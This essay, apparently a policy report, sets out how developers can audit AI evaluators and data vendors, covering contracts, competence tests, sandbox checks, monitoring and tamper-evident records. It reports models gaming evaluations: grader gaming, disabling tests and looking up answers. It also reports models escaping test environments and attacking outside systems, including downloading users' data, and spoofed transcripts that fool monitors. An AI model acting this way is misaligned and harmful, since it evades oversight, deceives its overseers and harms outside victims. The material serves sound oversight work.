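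The most ordinary objection is that audits take up staff time. Suppose the 12-person cyber evaluator has five customers, and each one's annual audit takes a combined 30 working days from the three engineers who run the test environments. The audits would then take 150 of the engineers' combined total of about 660 working days a year, or nearly a quarter, and those engineers are the people best placed to prevent the next mistake. If the customers shared one 40-day audit and each added a four-day check of its own exercises, the total would fall to 60 days, or 9%.

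These objections justify limiting inspection, but not refusing it. A reasonable clause would give each developer full access to its own runs and settings, and have an independent inspector examine everything that customers use in common. It would fix the schedule in advance and allow extra visits only after a specified event, such as an incident, so that a developer couldn't order an audit to punish an unwelcome result. Standard terms across the industry would help small evaluators, who may struggle to obtain these limits by themselves. NPR describes the balance of power between them and the developers as lopsided.

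### Which terms are public

Standard contract terms don't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. Anthropic has published two agreements that cover contractors in general, but it is unclear whether its evaluators sign either. It has also published the practices it asked cyber testers to commit to, but not a contract that enforces them. OpenAI has released contract excerpts that deal mainly with confidentiality and publication. In October it was still finalising contracts with the safety assessors it plans to embed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

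No complete contract between a developer and Irregular appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular warned its other customers in July voluntarily or because a contract required it.

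## Checking an evaluator's competence

A contract can give a developer the right to inspect an evaluator's work, but someone still has to judge whether the work is good. Evaluators need to understand the risk they are testing for, build and run a test that measures it, and run it safely. An organisation can be good at one of these and poor at another. AISI, for example, was able to write a hacking exercise that challenged the strongest models of July 2026, but it misjudged the danger of leaving them connected to the internet.

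### Three kinds of competence

An evaluator's knowledge of a risk depends on the particular people who work for it. A biology evaluator needs someone who knows which steps in making a pathogen defeat most novices, because a test of the easy steps is a poor measure of danger. A cyber evaluator needs people who have found and exploited real security flaws. An evaluator of model behaviour needs someone who can tell a model that is deceiving its overseers from one that is confused. The auditor can ask for these people's work histories and for a written explanation of why each task is relevant to the risk. An auditor who isn't a biologist can show the biology tasks to an outside biologist and ask what is missing.

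Subject experts don't necessarily know how to measure what an AI model can do. A virologist may write excellent questions and then leave the marking to an AI model whose marks nobody has compared with a human's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends making that comparison on a representative sample of answers, so the auditor can ask to see it. Other good evidence of competence includes trial runs, scoring rules the evaluator wrote before it saw any results, and errors it found and corrected in earlier work.

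To assess safety, the auditor looks for evidence that the engineers on this job have previously isolated a network, tested the isolation and stopped a run on request. Records of their sandbox checks from recent jobs are more useful than a written security policy.

A well-known client list is not evidence of any of this. Irregular had four leading developers as customers when its tests went wrong, and each may have been reassured by the presence of the others. Recommendations from within the field aren't much better. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, so a referee may be a former colleague.

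They also argue that any official approval of an evaluator should cover only defined categories of work. Approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms, for instance, shouldn't extend to assessing cyber capabilities. A developer can limit each entry on its own supplier list in the same way.

### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, and much of it suits AI evaluators. A laboratory must set competence requirements for each role that affects its results. It must then authorise named people for specific activities, such as developing a method, analysing results or approving a report, and keep records of their training and supervision. An AI evaluator might authorise seven engineers to run a hacking test but only two to change how the software scores it.

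The laboratory must also validate any method it has invented or modified, which means showing that the method suits its intended use. It can try the method on something with a known answer, vary the conditions to see whether the result holds, or compare the result with that of another method. Evaluators invent most tests of advanced AI themselves, so they would need to validate them. If rewording the instructions raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, for example, the score partly reflects the wording.

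Kalkar and colleagues stress that a person can apply a method perfectly even when the method can't support the conclusion. An evaluator could run a multiple-choice virology exam without error and still learn little about whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to identify what makes their results uncertain. In an AI test, this includes the choice of tasks, chance differences between attempts, and marking errors. The network warns that a model's answers can vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove randomness, because of how the company running the model processes requests. A score of 50% reported without a range is therefore incomplete.

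Finally, laboratories must compare their results with those of others where suitable comparisons exist. They usually do this through a proficiency test, in which an organiser gives several laboratories the same thing to measure and checks their answers against a reference value. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers.

Nuclear operators can accept such accreditation instead of doing their own survey, but AI developers don't yet have that option for most evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues found neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. For now, an auditor can take questions from the standard but will have to check the answers personally.

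ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. An auditor from such a body might confirm that a developer assesses risks before each release and assigns someone to deal with them. That takes skill in interviewing staff and examining records, but it doesn't involve measuring whether a model can break into a network.

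AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Besides its 20-day estimate, it has a rule, described by Kalkar and colleagues, that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. Both provisions make a sound result more likely, but an evaluator could follow them and still use a faulty test.

### Known answers and planted faults

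The simplest check on a test is to solve it with a known solution before any model tries. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation of a software package for hacking tests, explains how to automate this. The evaluator writes a script that carries out the correct steps, runs it in the real test environment and scores the result as usual. Anything less than a perfect score suggests a fault in the setup.

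Running a script that solves each test can keep an evaluator from mistaking a broken test for a model's failure. A change to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, once made many tests impossible to solve. An evaluator that missed the change would have reported the models as less capable than they were. The script should use only information that a model could obtain. If it opens a hidden file because its author knows where the flag (the text a model must find) is, it shows that the scoring works but not that the test can be solved by the intended route.

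Some test builders already have to provide this kind of evidence. The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who contribute tests to supply a log showing that a person or a leading model completed at least one example from each category of task. Contributors must also test any scoring software they write and check logs for technical failures. But one solved example is weak evidence for a set of 50 tasks, so an auditor might ask for a solution to every task that a safety decision depends on.

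The auditor can test whether the scoring accepts wrong answers by submitting an empty answer, a plausible wrong one and one that uses an obvious shortcut, all of which should fail. A known solution can't show this, because it only tests whether the scoring accepts a correct answer.

The auditor can test the evaluator's staff by planting faults in their material. For example, one transcript might show a model finding the flag in a leftover file, another might come from the wrong version of the model, and a third might have a score that breaks the scoring rules. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, where they are used to check analysts' work, and hiding them in routine work where possible. People who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual. One person at the evaluator has to know which transcripts are planted in order to keep them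 out of the report.

The auditor shouldn't rely on a handful of planted faults. If there are only five, a reviewer who notices 55% of such faults on average would still catch them all about one time in 20. With 20 planted faults, a reviewer would need to notice about 86% on average to have the same chance of catching them all. The auditor also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every transcript will never miss a fault.

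### Whether the evaluator looks for cheating

AI models can also introduce faults into an evaluation by solving tasks in ways the evaluator didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for both and published the results in late 2025.

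| Test | How models cheated | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Searched the internet for flags and published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up later versions of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version (exploiting a known security flaw) | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

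These are minimum figures, because CAISI's staff confirmed every success counted but their search could have missed others. On three of the four rows, the effect on the overall score would be tiny. On CVE-Bench, cheating added nearly five percentage points to the pass rate across all the logs. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the benchmark's developers have since closed such loopholes and that success rates fell.

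The models in CAISI's logs are old by now, and newer ones may cheat more. *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, from NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. METR's correction for GPT-5.4 also halved the estimate, a far larger change than anything in the table.

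Failed attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI reported that every model it checked for flag guessing had tried it on at least one Cybench task, and that none had succeeded. An evaluator that reports no attempts in several hundred runs of capable agents therefore probably didn't check carefully.

Cheating can raise or lower a model's score. A successful shortcut makes a model look more capable than it is, and makes models that followed the rules look worse by comparison. But some models on CVE-Bench edited a local copy of the server's code, which had no effect on the server they were attacking. A model that uses its limited attempts this way may score below its real ability.

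Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so CAISI used AI models to review them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three reviewer models receive each transcript, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more flags the transcript. CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers because staff can dismiss false alarms but can't examine cases that nobody flagged. An auditor can ask an evaluator for the instructions it gives its own reviewers, the number of runs it flagged, and its reasons for dismissing any of them.

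CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also describes CAISI's own mistakes, which the search turned up. Its instructions for CVE-Bench told models not to look up further information about the flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. CAISI had also run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. It now runs coding tests offline and limits cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. A competent evaluator may well have a list of mistakes like this, and I would worry more about one that lists none.

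### Comparing two evaluators

A developer can also have two evaluators test the same model. Both evaluators need the same model version, safeguards, tasks and budget, or their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to competence. Scores can also depend on which company runs the model, because some providers compress a model to save money, which weakens it. The network therefore advises evaluators to compare their results on a few practice tasks with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large gaps before the main test.

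Agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence if they use the same tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) adapts a method that reliability engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same AI model, this rises to 12%.

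Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same problems. The effective number of independent reviewers is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers count as 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them counts as more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. An auditor should find out which models each evaluator uses to review transcripts and have a person recheck some of the important results, although people and models may still struggle with the same difficult cases.

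### A worked proficiency comparison

Suppose an organiser gives an evaluator a model and 300 tasks. The reference pass rate, from a laboratory whose work the organiser has already checked, is 62%. The evaluator reports 50%. The organiser wants to know whether chance could explain the 12-point gap.

The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.8 points for the reference result. Laboratories usually double this to get an expanded uncertainty, *U*, which covers the true value about 95% of the time. Here *U* is about 5.6 points for the reference and 5.8 for the evaluator. The organiser then calculates the normalised error:

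*E* = (evaluator's result − reference result) / √(*U*²evaluator + *U*²reference)

Results from −1 to 1 pass. The evaluator's result is −12 / 8.0, or about −1.5, so the evaluator fails. If both laboratories had got the same pass rates on only 75 tasks, their uncertainties would have doubled and the evaluator would have passed.

| | 300 tasks | 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference result | 62% ± 5.6 points | 62% ± 11.2 points |
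| Evaluator's result | 50% ± 5.8 points | 50% ± 11.5 points |
| Normalised error | −1.5 (fails) | −0.75 (passes) |
| Smallest gap that fails | About 8 points | About 16 points |
| Chance of failing an evaluator whose method really scores 12 points low | About 84% | About 30% |

The evaluator is no better in the second case. An evaluator with this fault would pass a 75-task test about seven times in ten, so a pass is weak evidence of competence. Understating what a model can do is also the more dangerous error, because a developer might then release the model.

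Under the formula, an evaluator that reports a wider range of uncertainty is more likely to pass, so the organiser should set a limit on uncertainty beforehand. A limit of 6 points, for instance, would require about 280 tasks at a pass rate near 50%.

The calculation assumes that results on different tasks are independent, and that the two laboratories' errors are too. Both assumptions may be false. Suppose the 300 tasks are 30 groups of ten variations, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The tasks then provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The normalised error shrinks to about −0.9, so the evaluator passes after all.

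Using the same tasks in both laboratories reduces the uncertainty, because a hard task tends to be hard in both and the organiser can compare results task by task. Suppose the model passed 46 tasks only in the reference laboratory and 10 only in the evaluator's. The gap is still 12 points, but its expanded uncertainty falls to about 4.8, so chance is a much less likely explanation. The organiser can also search the transcripts of those 46 tasks for the cause, which could be a broken tool, a smaller budget, overly strict scoring or even a mistake by the reference laboratory.

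### The auditor's own competence

All these checks depend on an auditor who can carry them out and is willing to report the results. The best evidence on what makes a good supplier auditor comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits conducted between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, using records from one of the world's largest firms that audit working conditions for global brands.

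They counted the violations in each audit, from child labour to blocked fire exits, including only types that auditors interpret the same way everywhere. Some factories are worse than others, so they compared different audits of the same factory. They also allowed for whether the factory had advance notice, who paid, how many auditors came, and whether the visit was a follow-up.

Short and colleagues found that audit teams with more experience and more in-house training recorded more violations. They measured experience by the longest time any team member had worked at the firm, and training by the most courses any member had completed in skills such as spotting falsified payrolls. For teams with no member older than about 30, their estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' experience would record about 18% more violations than one whose longest-serving member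 had a single year. Each further year would add less.

Teams recorded fewer violations if any member had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look for the problems they already know about, or grow friendly with the managers. All-male teams also recorded fewer violations than teams that included women.

The study can't show how many violations there actually were. A team that records more may be more observant or just fussier about trivial breaches. The firm also didn't assign auditors at random, and a blocked fire exit is easier to recognise than a badly designed biology test. Still, the findings support hiring trained auditors and changing them regularly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests rotating evaluators who work inside AI companies, to limit how familiar they become with those companies.

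Adding one newcomer to a returning team may not be enough, because Short and colleagues counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before. A developer could send an entirely new team and have the old one leave detailed notes. Staffing a new team will be hard because so few people in the field are qualified, particularly since the team also needs someone who understands the tests. The developer could pair an auditor with a specialist, as the nuclear industry does, by choosing an experienced auditor from another industry and an engineer who has built test environments but never worked for the evaluator.

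## Checking test environments and records

An evaluator with excellent staff can still start a test on a badly configured network, so an auditor has to check individual evaluations as well as the firm. Detailed guidance for this is recent. In August 2026, Anthropic asked outside cyber testers to adopt a set of practices, mainly because the models they test lack the filters that would normally block an attack, and because hacking tests, which are run many thousands of times, reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

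In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices of their own in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI.

### Before the first run

A network diagram shows only the intended design, so someone has to test the environment's isolation by trying to reach outside systems from inside it, using the same account and machine settings that the model will get. The tester should repeat the attempt from a machine known to be online, because a broken test tool will report "no connection" everywhere. The test should cover more than loading a web page, since a firewall can block web pages and let other traffic through.

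If the model needs some outside access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist, which blocks every address not on it, and a monitored gateway for the permitted traffic. An auditor can test the allowlist by trying one address that is on it and several that aren't.

Ordinary tests need these checks too. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Mythos 5 was supposed to work out where a photograph was taken. The model found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic has since moved some evaluations offline and rebuilt others so that they no longer access live websites.

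A connection test can find open network connections, but not software flaws that a model could exploit to escape. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the exercise takes place without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

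A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a test environment is secure. If a model would find a way out in one attempt in 1,000, twenty attempts would miss the flaw 98% of the time, but an evaluation of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of hitting it. This is presumably why Anthropic wants partners to do this testing at length before they begin.

Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved. A broken task distorts the score, but Anthropic's concern is safety. An agent that can't complete a task often looks for another way, which may fall outside the permitted scope.

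A task can also become impossible halfway through. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 gave a machine an address that conflicted with another's, which made its own target unreachable. The model recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. During the run, the model tried to abort seven more times and also broke into a stranger's machine. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the abort command, and whether the run ends automatically if the target stops responding.

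The last check before a run is of invented names, which Irregular now says evaluators need to recheck every time. Searching for exact matches is too narrow, because one model went to a site whose name was only somewhat similar to the target's. Unused names can also be dangerous. The Mythos 5 incident began with fictional setup instructions that named a nonexistent software package, so the model was able to publish one under that name.

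An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by using web addresses that end in .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But a company with such an address looks fake, and many of these tests are supposed to look real.

### Why a boundary should be an instruction

Anthropic asks partners to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

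Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access can make matters worse, because the model can infer that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. An instruction to leave public websites alone still applies when the network is misconfigured, so a model that unexpectedly reaches one has a reason to comply whether or not it thinks the site is real.

An experiment on the Opus 4.7 incident supports this advice. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with small changes and counted how often the model acted against the real company's website. It did so in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company was real, in the form of a registration record showing that it was years old, barely changed the rate (67%). A notice from the website that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A forceful note in the user's message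 prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

The replays came from one incident and one older model, and Mythos 5 responded less to reminders about scope. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An instruction helps when the network fails, but it can't replace the network check.

### Requests, promises and independent checks

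Nearly all the evidence that evaluators now follow such practices comes from the organisations themselves. Anthropic hasn't published its partners' commitments or any test results. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its July incident and promised to tighten internet access, monitor runs as they happen and reconsider how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made these changes and can resume most of its evaluations. METR (2026) says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Both statements may well be right, but an auditor would still want to see the results behind them.

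METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents could provide some independent evidence, at least about what went wrong. In METR's other recent work on Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find weak reasoning, but it can't establish whether a partner's network is sealed.

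### Monitoring by rules, models and people

While a model is running, a monitor should compare its behaviour with the written scope. Anthropic wants its partners' monitors to cover the model's reasoning and network traffic as well as its actions.

Irregular found that ordinary security alarms flag nearly everything in a hacking test, so a useful monitor has to distinguish the attacks the exercise permits from those it doesn't. Anthropic's tests of its own monitors on transcripts from its first three incidents support Irregular's account.

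| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop public users from misusing Claude for hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Review after the run by another AI model | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Caught the incident, probably only because the model had described the harm |

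The filters in the first row would have prevented all three incidents, since a single flag ends the session. But they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, so they would have ended legitimate tests too.

In a sealed environment, a simple rule avoids this problem by ending the run whenever the model contacts a public address. The rule is less useful if the test permits some internet access. For example, a rule that allows connections to a software site may not distinguish between downloading a tool and tampering with someone's account.

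An AI model can make that kind of distinction if it has the written scope, but it can also be too trusting, as the reviewer in the third row was with Mythos 5. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the reviewer only the instructions, actions and results, the reviewer flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%. In the research model's incident, however, the actions alone didn't reveal that anyone had been harmed. An evaluator could reasonably run one reviewer with the reasoning and another without it.

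Human reviewers understand the context best, but there aren't enough of them. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 simulations, one goes out of scope, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff would have about 200 false alarms to dismiss, which at half an hour each is 100 hours of reading for a job that may last only two or three days. Irregular says manual review is insufficient but still necessary, and is expanding it. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

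The best arrangement for a sealed test probably combines a rule that blocks any outside connection, a model that looks for subtler violations, and people who review what the model flags and a sample of the rest.

The evaluator must also test the monitors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, in an environment. They also call for a policy on shutting down when a monitor fails. An auditor could ask staff to make a forbidden but harmless connection during a practice run and time how long the run takes to stop.

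Anthropic tested its newest blocking monitors on incidents it already knew about, so their success there may not carry over to the next one.

### Reconciling the runs

When the evaluation ends, someone has to confirm that the list of runs is complete. The list needs a source other than the run records, because a list compiled from those records would omit any run whose record is missing. Investigators of the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout encountered this problem with missing records.

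The developer can usually check the evaluator's records against its own, since the evaluator's software sends every query to the developer's servers. Suppose an evaluator reports 60 runs, but the developer's servers show 67 sessions under the evaluator's access key. Five of the seven extra sessions match debugging runs in the evaluator's log, but nobody can explain the other two, so the evaluation isn't ready to close. The evaluator's cloud bill provides another check, because it shows when each virtual machine was running.

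NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, which an evaluator builds for one job and then discards. This prevents one agent from leaving something behind for the next, but it also destroys any evidence that nobody has copied. The evaluator should save the logs and the files needed to rebuild the environment before deleting it. If a monitor has flagged the run, the evaluator should keep the environment itself.

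### What a random sample would have found

An auditor who can't read every transcript may want to read a random sample. Anthropic's published counts show how badly this would have worked. In its July search, six of 141,006 runs were affected. If a person reads *n* of *N* runs, and *k* of the *N* are affected, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

With *N* = 141,006 and *k* = 6, a sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six runs. The figures below are calculated from those counts, but Anthropic didn't sample this way. The last column accounts for four of the six runs belonging to one incident.

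| Runs read at random | Chance of finding at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Almost certain | 95% |

An auditor would have to read 55,400 of the 141,006 transcripts (39%) for a 95% chance of finding any incident, and would still probably miss at least one. At half an hour per transcript, that would take one person about 15 years. This assumes that the auditor recognises every affected run. An auditor who overlooks one in five would need to read about 69,300. No sample could have included the January incident, because its transcript wasn't among the 141,006.

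A connection test can find an open connection before any model has run, whereas transcripts show it only after a model has used it. Environments that share a setting also share any fault in it. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 left its test environment in January by the same route that the research model used later, although the two were attempting different challenges. A single test of that route in January would probably have exposed the fault in both environments.

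A single test is less convincing if the setting varies between environments. If 5% of an evaluator's environments have the fault, testing one at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and it takes 59 random tests to raise that chance to 95%. Software can cover every environment with little extra effort by running the test automatically each time one starts.

Even this would miss a change that an engineer makes during a run, or an unknown software flaw like the one in the Hugging Face case. It also would not have flagged the connection at AISI, which AISI had opened on purpose. The auditor still has to read some transcripts, but should choose most of them for unusual traffic, failed targets or very long runs, and only a few at random.

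### What a run record contains

A run record needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there to work out what happened. SC Media's columnist thinks AI testing contracts should also require a much shorter "receipt" for every evaluation run, with the details needed to trace a fault. The table combines the columnist's list with the records an auditor would need.

| Field | Who should hold the original | On the receipt? |
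|---|---|---|
| Run number, dates, and whether it was a trial or a final run | Evaluator | Dates only |
| Model version and safeguards | Developer | Yes |
| Version of the environment and of the harness that connects the model to it | Evaluator | Yes |
| Network access actually in force | Evaluator | Yes |
| List of permitted targets | Both | Yes |
| Whether other customers shared the equipment | Evaluator | Yes |
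| Instructions, reasoning, actions and results | Developer | No |
| Network traffic | Evaluator, on a system the model can't reach | No |
| Approvals, alerts and the reasons for dismissing them | Whoever made the decision | No |
| Reference number for the stored evidence | Both | Yes |

The network log has to be independent of the model. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in that case were spoofed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the co-founder of a security company, advises checking an agent's account of itself against logs the agent didn't write. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound.

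### Making later changes detectable

An evaluator that discovers an embarrassing mistake may be tempted to alter its logs to hide it. Auditors usually detect this with a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint.

The evaluator calculates a fingerprint for each run record when the run ends. It then pairs the fingerprints, calculates a new one from each pair, and repeats this until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The evaluator sends the final fingerprint to an outside witness, such as the developer or a public log. If anyone later alters a record, a final fingerprint recalculated from the records will no longer match the witness's copy.

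This arrangement also helps with confidentiality, because the evaluator can prove that one record belongs to the set without revealing any other customer's records. The evaluator shows that record and one fingerprint from each round, which would be only 18 fingerprints for a set as large as Anthropic's 141,006 runs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it. An agent's own account gets 0. Ordinary logs get 1 because the agent can't alter them, but the company that keeps them can. Records whose fingerprint is held by an outside witness get 2, since nobody can then change them unnoticed. A dishonest firm could still invent a record before calculating its fingerprint, so grade 3 requires special hardware that certifies which software produced the record. Grade 2 seems a reasonable target for most evaluations because it needs only standard software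 and a willing witness.

A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider collecting copies of web pages that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because the copies might be partial. In 74 cases the copy was exactly as large as the collecting software allowed. Each fingerprint would have been correct, but for only part of a page. They propose noting in every important record whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to state how it chose the 141,006 runs for its July search, which might have led someone to ask about the missing batch sooner.

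### Tracing a fault through receipts

Suppose an evaluator discovers in August that version 14 of its network settings let traffic out. It searches its receipts for version 14 and finds 2,300 runs for four customers since May. It sends each customer a list of that customer's runs. It then searches the network logs for all of those runs and finds nine with outside contact. People read the transcripts of those nine in full.

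Finding out which runs a fault affected can take a long investigation if there are no receipts. SC Media lists the usual obstacles, such as expired logs, a testing team that never saw the version number, and a changed setting with no record of which jobs used it. Meanwhile, customers don't know whether their results are sound. With receipts, Irregular's customers could have checked their own runs against the faulty version as soon as Irregular identified it.

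Receipts can also contain copied mistakes. If Irregular had issued them in spring 2026 by copying the network policy from its documents, they would probably have read "no internet access", because that is what everyone believed. The column is for the "effective" policy, the one actually in force, so software should fill it in from the live settings and the result of the connection test. The software should also add a fingerprint of the settings file, so that the evaluator can trace a faulty version even if it was mislabeled.

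### How long to keep the records

The strongest argument for keeping all records is that nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. Anthropic could find the January incident only because the transcript still existed. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that almost no other developer could match the scale of Anthropic's wider search. A small evaluator would struggle to store that many transcripts, let alone search them.

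Stored records also attract thieves. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026. In May, it says, others probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A theft from an archive that contains working attack code might do more harm than many of the faults the archive would help investigate.

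Records of a break-in can also contain the victim's data. During the Opus 4.7 incident, the model downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories from the company it attacked. A full record of such an incident includes this data, but deleting the record may destroy the victim's best evidence of what the model took. The evaluator could keep the sensitive parts under restricted access until the victim and any investigators have what they need.

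Different records therefore need different retention periods. Receipts are tiny and contain nothing dangerous, so an evaluator can keep them for years. Network logs should be kept for at least a year. That figure is a judgement, but it leaves some margin over the roughly seven months between the January incident and its discovery. Transcripts should be kept for as long as the logs, but ideally only in encrypted form on the developer's systems once the results are final.

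Whenever anyone finds a fault, routine deletion should stop for every run that used the same settings. The receipts identify those runs.

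## Checking data vendors and their workers

A data vendor may supply thousands of workers, who compare a model's answers, write examples for it to learn from, and try to provoke it into harmful replies. The developer may know most of them only by account number, whereas an authorisation record can name every engineer at a cyber-testing firm.

### How developers buy data work

A developer usually writes the instructions and hires a vendor, which recruits workers itself or pays a subcontractor to find them. The workers log in to a platform, a website that shows them tasks and collects their answers. Either the vendor or the developer may run the platform.

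| Level | What the developer can usually see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The contract, the invoices and the finished labels | How the vendor screened and trained people |
| Platform | Accounts, login times and answers, especially if the developer runs it | Whether the account holder is the person at the keyboard |
| Subcontractor | A name, if the contract requires the developer's consent | Its wages, staff turnover and own subcontractors |
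| Worker | An account number and a quality score | Identity, expertise and working conditions |

The price a developer pays a data vendor is a poor guide to the conditions of the vendor's workers. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and supervisors.

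Vendors can also misunderstand a lab's instructions. In a later pilot project, Sama collected images for OpenAI, including some that are illegal to possess in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal images and blamed a miscommunication, much as Anthropic later did over Irregular's network.

An audit designed for an evaluator won't suit a workforce like this. In the invented example used earlier for risk tiers, the cyber evaluator had 12 people with access and the feedback vendor had 4,000. If 10% of the vendor's workers leave and are replaced each month, and everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 53% of the workers an auditor checked in January will still be there in July. The auditor therefore has to examine how the vendor admits new workers as well as checking its current ones.

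Many data workers are also paid by the task. If a comparison of two answers pays 50 cents, a worker who spends three minutes reading them carefully earns $10 an hour, while one who skims them in a minute earns $30. A salaried engineer has no such reason to hurry, although a launch deadline can have a similar effect.

Finally, an evaluator normally runs a fixed set of tasks, but many data workers hold open-ended conversations and choose what to ask, so a developer can't list every permitted question in advance.

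### Eleven months without biological filters

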